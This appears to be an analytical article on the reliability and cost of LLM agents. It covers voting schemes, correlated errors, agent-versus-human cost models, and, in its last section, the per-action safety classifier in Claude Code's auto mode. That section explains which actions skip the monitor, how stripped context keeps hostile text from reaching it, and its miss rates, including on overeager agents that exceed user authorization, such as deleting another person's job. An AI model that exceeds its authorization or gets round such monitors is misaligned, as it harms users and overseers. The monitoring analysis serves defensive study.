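Because no call includes the history, the prompt stays about the same size. An ordinary agent loop that added 500 tokens per step would process about 275 trillion input tokens over a million steps. Those tokens would cost $55 million even at Claude Fable 5.2's cache-read price, and the history would exceed the context window long before the last step.

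MAKER also discards any answer that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens, then calls the model again. The researchers first used software to repair badly formatted answers, but found that bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model miscounted the legal moves and then kept contradicting itself until it reached the token limit.

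### How large a lead the vote needs

For each move, MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The math is simplest with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

If the right answer wins, it has n + k votes and the wrong answer has n. Any particular sequence of votes with that result has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping every vote in the sequence produces one in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first sequence is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of n. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, so the odds of the right answer winning are also (p ÷ (1 − p))^k to 1. In terms of probability:

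chance that a step is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds that the right answer wins the vote are 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 to 1, so a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by an average of 2p − 1, so reaching a lead of k takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) calls. That is 3.06 calls per step, or about 3,060 for the whole task, instead of 23 million.

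The table shows how far each value of k goes at p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Calls per step | Longest task with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.00 | 10 steps |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1,000 steps |
| 3 | 3.06 | 100,000 steps |
| 4 | 4.08 | 10 million steps |

Raising k by one multiplies the odds by 99, which allows about 99 times as many steps. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If f is a small acceptable chance of failure for the whole task, then roughly:

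k = ln(s ÷ f) ÷ ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The total cost is the number of steps, s, multiplied by the calls per step, so it grows as s log s. The votes on a step can run at the same time, so voting doesn't have to make the task much slower.

Each vote has to cover a small piece of work. If each call made 100 moves, only 37% of calls would get them all right at p = 0.99, and the cost per move would rise by a factor of about 2.7. With 1,000 moves per call, it would rise by a factor of about 23,000, because so few calls would get every move right.

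### Choosing the model

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a random sample of moves, then projected the cost of a run with a 95% chance of no errors. The table gives some of their results, with the calls per move calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Wrong moves | k | Calls per move | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
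| gpt-oss-20B | $0.20 | 3.58% | 6 | 6.5 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $1.60 | 0.22% | 3 | 3.0 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini, low effort | $4.40 | 0.18% | 3 | 3.0 | $9,400 |
| Kimi-K2 | $3.00 | 3.93% | 6 | 6.5 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.40 | 35.71% | 29 | 101 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 18.39% | 12 | 19 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but it makes so many errors that the run would have cost twelve times as much. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1 mini, but not few enough to reduce k, so paying more for it had no benefit. Llama 3.2 3B got every move wrong, so voting could not correct its errors.

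The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B, and reliability matters over millions of calls. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.1 for most votes. At a temperature of 1.0, its error rate was 0.40% and the projected cost was $4,900.

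Without voting, GPT-4.1 mini would make an error about every 455 moves, and its chance of finishing the puzzle would be about 1 in 10^1003. With k = 3, the formula puts that chance at 99%. In the actual run, it got all 1,048,575 moves right. At current prices, GPT-6 Luna could do the same run for about $1,000 if it used as many tokens and made no more errors.

The first three votes settled most moves, but move 10,241 took 18. In some calls, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg. It gave the same wrong move in each of these calls but described the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted two separate answers, which probably helped the right answer win.

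A few lines of code could have rejected that move as illegal. With a perfect check on each move, the system would need only 1 ÷ p calls per step, or 1.01 at p = 0.99. Ordinary code could also solve the whole puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle only to test whether a model can follow a long procedure without mistakes.

### Retrying, voting or using a stronger model

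The next table compares three ways to complete a task. The cheap model has p = 0.99, and the stronger one has p = 0.9999 but costs ten times as much per call. Each figure is the average cost of a success, measured in calls to the cheap model, if a free check at the end catches every failure and the agent then starts again.

| Steps | Retry with the cheap model | Vote with the cheap model | Use the stronger model |
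|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 273 | 206 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 23 million | 2,260 | 11,050 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^47 | 30,900 | 271,800 |

Retrying is cheapest for tasks of up to about 70 steps, but it requires a way to recognize a failed attempt and undo it. Voting is cheapest for the longer tasks here, and it needs no final check if k is high enough. For 1,000 steps, the stronger model would be cheapest only if it cost less than about twice as much per call as the cheap model. It may still be the only option when the cheap model is usually wrong or when a program can't tell whether two answers match.

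In an ordinary agent, the call for each vote has to include the history. The 100-call session priced earlier costs $3.36 on Fable 5.2. With three votes per step, it would cost about $7.75 if the first call stored the new text in the cache and the other two read it from there. If the program sent all three calls at once, each would have to write the new text to the cache, and the session would cost about $10. On Luna, the three-vote session would cost at most 27 cents, so voting with a very cheap model can still cost far less than making one call per step to an expensive model.

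### Work without a fixed plan

The calculation depends on conditions that are easy to meet in a puzzle. The most obvious is that MAKER receives the strategy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on the Towers of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, also puts the best strategy in the prompt. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson's team had GPT-4.1 mini break multiplication problems into parts itself and vote on how to do it. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. That is a promising start, but multiplication has a single correct answer and well-known ways to divide up the work.

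The error rate may also change during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. One possible reason, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, is that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context, which making the model larger doesn't solve alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends modeling the risk of error as dependent on the history, but warns that harder tasks may account for part of the effect.

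But p^s underestimates how often agents succeed when they can recover from mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a test can read the report and fix its code. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that finding and correcting the first error matters more than lowering the error rate, because agents often can't see what they did wrong. MAKER avoids the problem of earlier mistakes by leaving the history out of its prompts. It can do this because the positions of 20 disks fit in a few lines. Most real agents can't, because the state of something like a software project takes much more text to describe.

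### When the votes share a mistake

Voting removes random errors, but if a model usually gives the same wrong answer at a particular step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. If this happened at one step in 10,000, a 1,000-step task would fail about 10% of the time, no matter how high k was.

Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. That rules out a strong overlap in errors, since about 22 moves would have been wrong twice if both runs had failed on the same ones. But the test couldn't rule out a few error-prone moves in a million, and in the full run the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding long and malformed answers helped mainly by removing some of these cases.

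*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of correlated votes is worth. For n votes whose errors have an average correlation of c:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

When the errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to only about ten independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

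Using different models may not be enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Repeating one model can add even less. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict people's votes, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-represented group.

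These studies cover judgments and exam questions, where a misconception can affect every answer. A misconception is less likely when the task is to follow a two-sentence rule about disks. Many of an agent's decisions probably fall between these two cases.

### Voting on real websites

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested voting on agents that use a web browser. At each step, the model gpt-oss-120b proposed several actions, and the agent took the most popular one. They also tried an arbiter, an extra call to the same model that chooses among the proposals. The tests used WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks that usually take 8 to 12 steps, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites that take about 17 steps.

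| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| 5 proposals, arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| 5 proposals, arbiter only when votes are divided | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

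The simple formula predicts a much larger gain. A success rate of 38.8% over ten steps corresponds to p = 0.91 at each step. If the errors were independent, a vote among five proposals would raise the ten-step success rate to about 94%, but it rose to only 42.4%. Most of the failures must therefore come from something that repeated sampling doesn't fix, such as a misunderstanding of the page that the proposals share.

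Votes can also split when agents word the same action differently. Two agents may both report that a search found nothing, but one writes "N/A" and the other "Not found." Lee and colleagues used a small model to merge equivalent actions. On a third set of web tasks, voting among 32 proposals without merging lowered the success rate from 83.3% to 80.1%. With merging, the rate was 84.5% with 8 proposals and 82.1% with 16. They suspect that split votes also explain the decline on Online-Mind2Web.

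The arbiter worked best when the proposals disagreed. When they mostly agreed, it sometimes overruled a correct majority. The agent completed 46.9% of tasks in which the arbiter never overruled a strong majority, but only 29.6% of those in which it did so at least twice. Consulting the arbiter only on divided votes avoided many of these mistakes and saved tokens. The results in the last row are somewhat optimistic because they use the best settings the researchers found for each benchmark. The average across all the settings they tried on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

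Even the best method used more tokens per success than a single proposal, about 850,000 versus 250,000 on WebArena-Lite and 2.9 million versus 750,000 on Online-Mind2Web. Caching would narrow the gap in dollars, because the proposals at each step share most of their input. The extra spending makes sense if a failed task is expensive, or if no one can tell which tasks failed and need retrying.

### Actions that can't be undone

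Retrying a whole task can repeat actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that saving the agent's local state doesn't solve this. Voting is safer because the model can propose an action many times before the program carries it out once.

The agent can also use more votes where a mistake would do the most damage. At p = 0.99, raising k from 3 to 5 takes about two extra calls per step. If five of 100 steps are irreversible, that adds about ten calls to the roughly 300 the agent already makes. But the extra votes won't fix a misunderstanding of what the user wants.

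A check written in ordinary code doesn't share the model's errors and costs almost nothing to run. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested one on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The parts that checked only the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

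Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are invalid and it makes no other errors. If it used Althoubi's full check and tried again after each rejection, it would complete 1,000 steps about 62% of the time, with 1.12 calls per step. With voting instead, it would succeed 99.9% of the time but need almost three times as many calls. The check can't catch a valid command that does the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong folder.

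A second model can look for that kind of mistake, but it needs careful instructions. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) uses one to review a customer service agent's actions. The verifier's prompt requires it to reject changes to an order until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. The prompt also has to explicitly allow customer lookups, since the verifier could otherwise block the lookup the agent needs to confirm that identity.

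## What agents cost compared with human wages

Voting, retries and checks use extra inference to make an agent more reliable. How much extra inference is worth paying for depends on the cost of the alternative, which is usually paying a person to do the work.

The best-known data for this comparison come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Horizons have doubled every few months, and many forecasts of automation extend that trend. But a time horizon doesn't include the cost of running the agent. METR is measuring the best a model can do, so it lets each model work until using more tokens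 no longer helps.

### Dividing the budget by the length of the task

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examined in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether longer time horizons were coming from higher spending. He defined an hourly rate for agents, like a contractor's, as the cost of completing a task at the model's time horizon divided by the hours that task takes a person.

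Ord derived this rate from a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at each budget per task. He didn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR often keeps a model running long after it has stopped improving. On each model's curve, he looked for the point with the lowest cost per hour of human work. Up to that point, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon, until the curve is almost flat.

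The rates at these cheapest points ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Rates were much higher near the models' limits. The last column below shows Ord's rates multiplied by the task lengths.

| Model | Task length | Cost per hour of human work | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
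| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, a model that first reaches a new horizon may be too expensive to use on tasks of that length, and real applications will fall further and further behind METR's trend. He noted that the chart covers only a few models, and that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of the older o1, so the true costs of those models could be several times lower.

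### What successful runs cost

In 2026 a critic of Ord's analysis used METR's public records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon and divided the inference cost of each run by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio was about 3% for the frontier models of the time, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At Ord's human wage of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 of inference for each hour of human work.

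The main objection to Ord's method is that it divides the price of a very long task by the length of a much shorter one. When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks that take a person one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29, but on the chart it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The budget is the most that any run may spend, and many runs finish far below it. Raising it above $10 makes little difference to tasks that GPT-5 already completes for a dollar or two, and mainly lets the model finish some tasks that take a person 4 to 16 hours. Those successes raise the whole fitted curve, including the point where it crosses 50%. The critic found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

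The critic also calculated how fast horizons would have grown under a spending limit. For each task length, the critic multiplied the probability that the model succeeds by the probability that a successful run stays within the limit. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the result is at least 50%. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, or there was no limit. A limit of one thirty-second would allow $3.75 for a one-hour task at $120 an hour. Such a limit shortens the horizon on any given date and rules out some models, but it barely slows the growth.

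### Failures, cheap successes and estimated prices

Agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the median success cost less than typical work. The critic acknowledged this and repeated the calculation for the task length that each model completes 80% of the time, where fewer expensive tasks are excluded because the model failed them. Agents still cost much less than humans, though o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive at that length.

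Leaving out failed runs also makes agents look cheaper. When the critic included them, the medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on failed runs, but changed little for most other models. Even then, a median may not reflect a few very expensive runs. Suppose, pessimistically, that GPT-5 attempts tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Half of its runs succeed for $1.29 each, and the other half use up a $10 budget and fail. Each success then costs $11.29, close to the budget Ord's method would use. A person at $120 an hour would cost $180, so the agent still costs about 6% as much.

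Both sides relied on estimated prices. The upward trend in Ord's data depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, whose prices are doubtful. For most runs, the critic had only the total number of tokens and priced them as if half were input and half were output. Because agents mostly reread cached text, pricing every token of the earlier 100-call session on Claude Fable 5.2 this way would give $167 instead of $3.36. The method came reasonably close on a few runs for which METR had recorded the exact cost, so METR's totals probably don't include every repeated reading of the history. Any remaining error of this kind would make the agents look too expensive.

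The critic has the better evidence on what a typical successful task costs. Ord's chart is still useful for the narrower question of how much it costs to push a model to saturation, which he defines as the point where spending 10% more extends its horizon by only 1%. The critic doesn't deny that extra spending can extend horizons, but expects any gains to come on top of METR's trend. Neither analysis includes the time a person spends checking the agent's work, because METR's tasks come with a way to score the result.

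### The budget at which a person becomes cheaper

METR considers the lack of a fixed budget a limitation of time horizons. In July 2026 it proposed the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster.

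METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six changes that together made training 9.8% faster, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each accepted change from its code and discussion. That gave about 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model's estimates tended to be lower than the hours contributors reported. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

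Six models then tried to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran their solutions many times, because random variation in training made some of the gains look larger than they were. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The horizons of the other four ranged from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, having made training about 1.3% faster after spending $3,300, which is about what a person would have achieved for the same money.

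The agents found most of their improvements early. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes the ones it can reach and running it again doesn't help it reach higher. An agent can therefore cost a few percent of a person's wages on many separate tasks and still be unable to take over a long project. Contributors have put about $250,000 worth of labor into the speedrun, so a horizon of $3,300 covers only a small part of it.

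Tokens were also a minor part of these agents' costs. GPU experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the spending, partly because METR's setup encouraged the agents to run many of them.

The results depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

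The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out the research papers that inspired some changes and about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. A higher human cost would lengthen the horizons. But the horizons also include changes that the contest's maintainer would reject, such as tricks that work only at the exact target score. The maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so current horizons are probably longer.

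### When a failed attempt leaves nothing

An agent that stalls on the speedrun still leaves a slightly faster program, but on many other tasks a failed attempt is worth nothing and someone has to pay for another. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) modeled how these repeated attempts affect cost as tasks get longer.

The model starts from an earlier analysis in which Ord treated an agent's risk of failure as the same in every hour of a task, so that errors compound much as they do in the million-step puzzle. An agent with a time horizon of T hours then completes a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t ÷ T), and needs an average of 2^(t ÷ T) attempts per success. If each hour of work costs c, then:

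cost per success = c × t × 2^(t ÷ T)

A person's cost grows only in proportion to t, so beyond some length the agent becomes more expensive. Cutting the price per token lowers c, which only multiplies the result, while lengthening the horizon changes the exponent.

Ord commented that the risk probably isn't constant. A reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton suggested that an agent which gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour. Stakenborg published a revised model the next day. In it, the chance of success is:

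chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^r)

With r = 1, this is the original formula. A lower r means the risk falls faster as the work goes on. Hamilton estimated r at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, and Stakenborg used 0.7. The table compares both versions for an agent that has a five-hour horizon and costs $17.60 per hour of human work, against a person at $150 an hour.

| Task length | Success, constant risk | Cost per success | Success, falling risk | Cost per success | Human cost |
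|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33.0% | $427 | 38.2% | $369 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | $2,588 | 20.9% | $1,346 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | $11,767 | 12.5% | $3,375 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $180,000 | 5.1% | $13,744 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | $92 million | 0.8% | $176,000 | $12,000 |

With the correction, a person becomes cheaper than the agent at a little over 24 hours, rather than about 16. The correction also makes the cost of checking matter more. Ord suggested that human verification, rather than inference, might make long tasks uneconomic. If a reviewer spends a fifth of the task's length on each attempt, reviewing costs $30 per hour of task length, compared with $17.60 for the agent. The 40-hour task then costs about $37,000 per success, six times the human price.

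Stakenborg's inference price of $17.60 an hour (80 steps at 22 cents each) now looks high. On Fable 5.2, the first 80 calls of the session priced earlier would cost about $2.56. Review would then make up more than 90% of the cost, so cheaper tokens would hardly reduce the total.

The five-hour horizon is out of date too. With review included, a 10-hour horizon reduces the cost of the 40-hour task to about twice the human price, and a 20-hour horizon reduces it to roughly the human price. If horizons have kept doubling every three to seven months since February, the leading models have already passed 10 hours and may have passed 20.

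The assumption that an agent can complete any task given enough attempts is weaker. METR's success rates are averages over many tasks, so a 50% rate might mean that an agent nearly always completes half of them and never completes the rest, no matter how much is spent on retries. Bai and colleagues' tests on software bugs partly support this, since all eight of their models failed on the same 100 problems out of 500.

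In practice, a company can let the agent try once and give the task to a person if it fails. This saves money on average if:

chance of success > (inference + review) ÷ human cost

If inference costs 3% of what a person would charge and review costs another 20%, the agent needs to succeed at least 23% of the time to break even. If an automatic test can replace the reviewer, a 3% success rate is enough.

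### What OpenAI's researchers spend

At OpenAI, agents cost more than the small fraction of their users' salaries that these calculations suggest. The table shows how much inference the median researcher there used per day in 2026, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

| Period | Median per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| Late March | $14 |
| July | $162 |
| Mid-August | Over $600 |
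| November report | $2,400 |

The March figure comes from the investor Tunguz, and the July figure from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives the August figure, and its November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, gives the latest one. Emberson calculated the recent growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Spending can't grow at that rate for long, because a year of monthly doubling would raise $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day.

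METR considers $150 an hour a reasonable wage for a junior AI researcher, which comes to $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's daily inference cost was half that amount in August and twice that amount by the November report. At the 90th percentile, the daily cost was over $7,000 in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 for top researchers in November.

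OpenAI is an unusual customer because it doesn't pay its own list prices or limit how much AI its staff can use. Its researchers may also get new models early. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when they gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, most of the researchers use agents sparingly compared with a small group who run many at once.

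Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a cost of 3% of human wages. At that rate, $2,400 would buy the equivalent of 533 hours of human work, so the median researcher would get an extra 67 working days of work done every day. OpenAI reports nothing close to that. In August its research agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and an hour of running time doesn't necessarily produce an hour of useful work.

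Real research is probably much more expensive to automate than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear result. Researchers also have agents watch training runs, try ideas that lead nowhere and work on problems that nobody would have paid a person to look at. Agents still need human help, too. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. According to Udinmwen, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by the November report, while the rest still needed help or failed.

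### Low prices and rising bills

A company's total bill can rise quickly while agents stay cheap compared with people:

daily bill = cost as a share of wages × hourly wage × hours of human work per task × tasks per day

Suppose a developer who is paid $120 an hour gives agents ten tasks a day that would each take a person an hour. If the agents cost 3% as much as a person, the bill is $36 a day. A year later, better models can handle four-hour tasks, and the developer gives them 40 a day. The agents still cost 3% as much as a person, but the bill is now $576 a day. Hiring people for the same work would cost $19,200 a day, but counting the difference as savings exaggerates them, because no one would have approved that expense and most of the work would never have been done.

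Falling prices encourage this kind of growth. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. A company's bill would shrink at that rate if it kept the same tasks and standard of performance, but developers tend to move to the newest model, ask for more reasoning and run more agents in parallel.

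Budgets set a year in advance don't allow for this. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, so it would have needed three times as much for the full year even if its use had stopped growing. Some companies made matters worse by encouraging heavy use. 凤凰网 describes leaderboards that ranked employees by how much AI they used, which led to "tokenmaxxing," or using as many tokens as possible with little regard for results. By the summer of 2026, more companies were finding that productivity gains might not justify the cost.

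A monthly allowance per employee is a simple way for a company to limit spending, but once it runs out, it blocks useful tasks as well as wasteful ones, even a $1 task that would save an hour of work. A limit on each attempt is better targeted because it mainly stops runs that have already cost far more than usual. In Bai and colleagues' tests, such runs were no more likely to succeed than cheaper ones. The calculations with METR's data also suggest that even a tight per-attempt limit would give up little of the progress in what agents can do.

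Changing the default model or effort setting can save more, because many users keep the default. On Cursor's benchmark, moving from Claude Opus 5 at low effort to Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort added 7.7 points to the score and about $15 to the cost of each task. If a failed task takes an hour of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, the extra points are worth about $9 per task. At $200 an hour, they would be worth slightly more than they cost.

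Charging each team for the tokens it uses leaves that decision to the people who know how much a failure would harm them. This works less well for safety checks and monitoring, because the team pays for a check on every action, while much of the harm from an agent that deletes the wrong data may fall on someone else.

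## A safety check on each action in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code originally needed the user's approval before most commands and file changes. This protects users only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Users rejected plans more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

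In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The second model is a classifier that allows or blocks each action it reviews.

### What it costs to ask a person

At $120 an hour, five seconds of a developer's attention costs about 17 cents. The average call in the 100-call session priced earlier costs about 3 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. If the developer spent five seconds approving each of 40 commands in that session, their time would cost $6.67, about twice as much as the model. The agent also has to wait for each answer, so the developer can't leave it to work alone.

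More requests can also reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical reviewers, one who gets five requests a day and one who gets 500. The second is more likely to approve a malicious action, because by the three-hundredth routine request they are approving out of habit.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The sample wasn't representative, but it suggests that people who review code carefully can still approve commands without checking them closely.

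Other users avoid permission requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined, and in 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically.

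### Actions that skip the check

A check on every action would be expensive, so auto mode exempts those Anthropic considers low-risk. Claude Code can read and search files without a check because this doesn't change anything. It can also edit most files inside the project, since developers can review and reverse those edits with version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest approval rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands run unchecked.

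Exempting edits from the check saves money, but dangerous edits can go unchecked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests. In that test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones overall.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review, and a second model reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. The paper recommends adjusting the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review. An action that the sandbox already permits adds no review cost, and the reviewer can't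 block it by mistake.

### The price of one check

Auto mode launched with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, as its classifier, regardless of which model ran the agent. Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default.

The check is a cascade with two stages. In stage one, the classifier writes a single token that either allows the action or flags it. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, stage two gives the same model the same text with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Stage two can therefore reuse almost all of stage one's cached prompt.

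Claude Code removes tool outputs and the agent's explanations from the history it sends to the classifier, leaving mostly the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic did this mainly for security, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the classifier directly and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier also did worse on Anthropic's tests when it received the removed text. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

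Removing that text also makes the check much cheaper. Suppose an agent's history is 100,000 tokens long, and the shortened version the classifier reads is 15,000 tokens, including the classifier's instructions. Each check adds 500 new tokens, stage one flags 8.5% of actions, and stage two writes 300 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the average cost per check, using Sonnet 5's August 2026 prices except in the last row.

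| Design | Average cost per check |
|---|---|
| Two stages, as in auto mode | 0.48 cents |
| Reasoning on every action | 0.73 cents |
| Two stages, but stage two can't use the cache | 0.72 cents |
| Two stages, with the full history | 2.3 cents |
| Two stages, on Fable 5.2 | 0.93 cents |

Using two stages cuts the cost by about a third, but almost all of the saving depends on the cache. Shortening the history matters more, because the classifier reads it on every check. The choice of model matters less than you would expect from the token prices. Fable 5.2's output costs four times as much as Sonnet 5's, but stage one produces almost no output, and cached text costs the same on both models.

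At 0.48 cents each, 40 checks would add 19 cents to the $3.36 session, or about 6%. They would also add little delay, since stage one needs only one output token.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured the check's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The table shows the results at launch.

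| Test | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases of overeager agents | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

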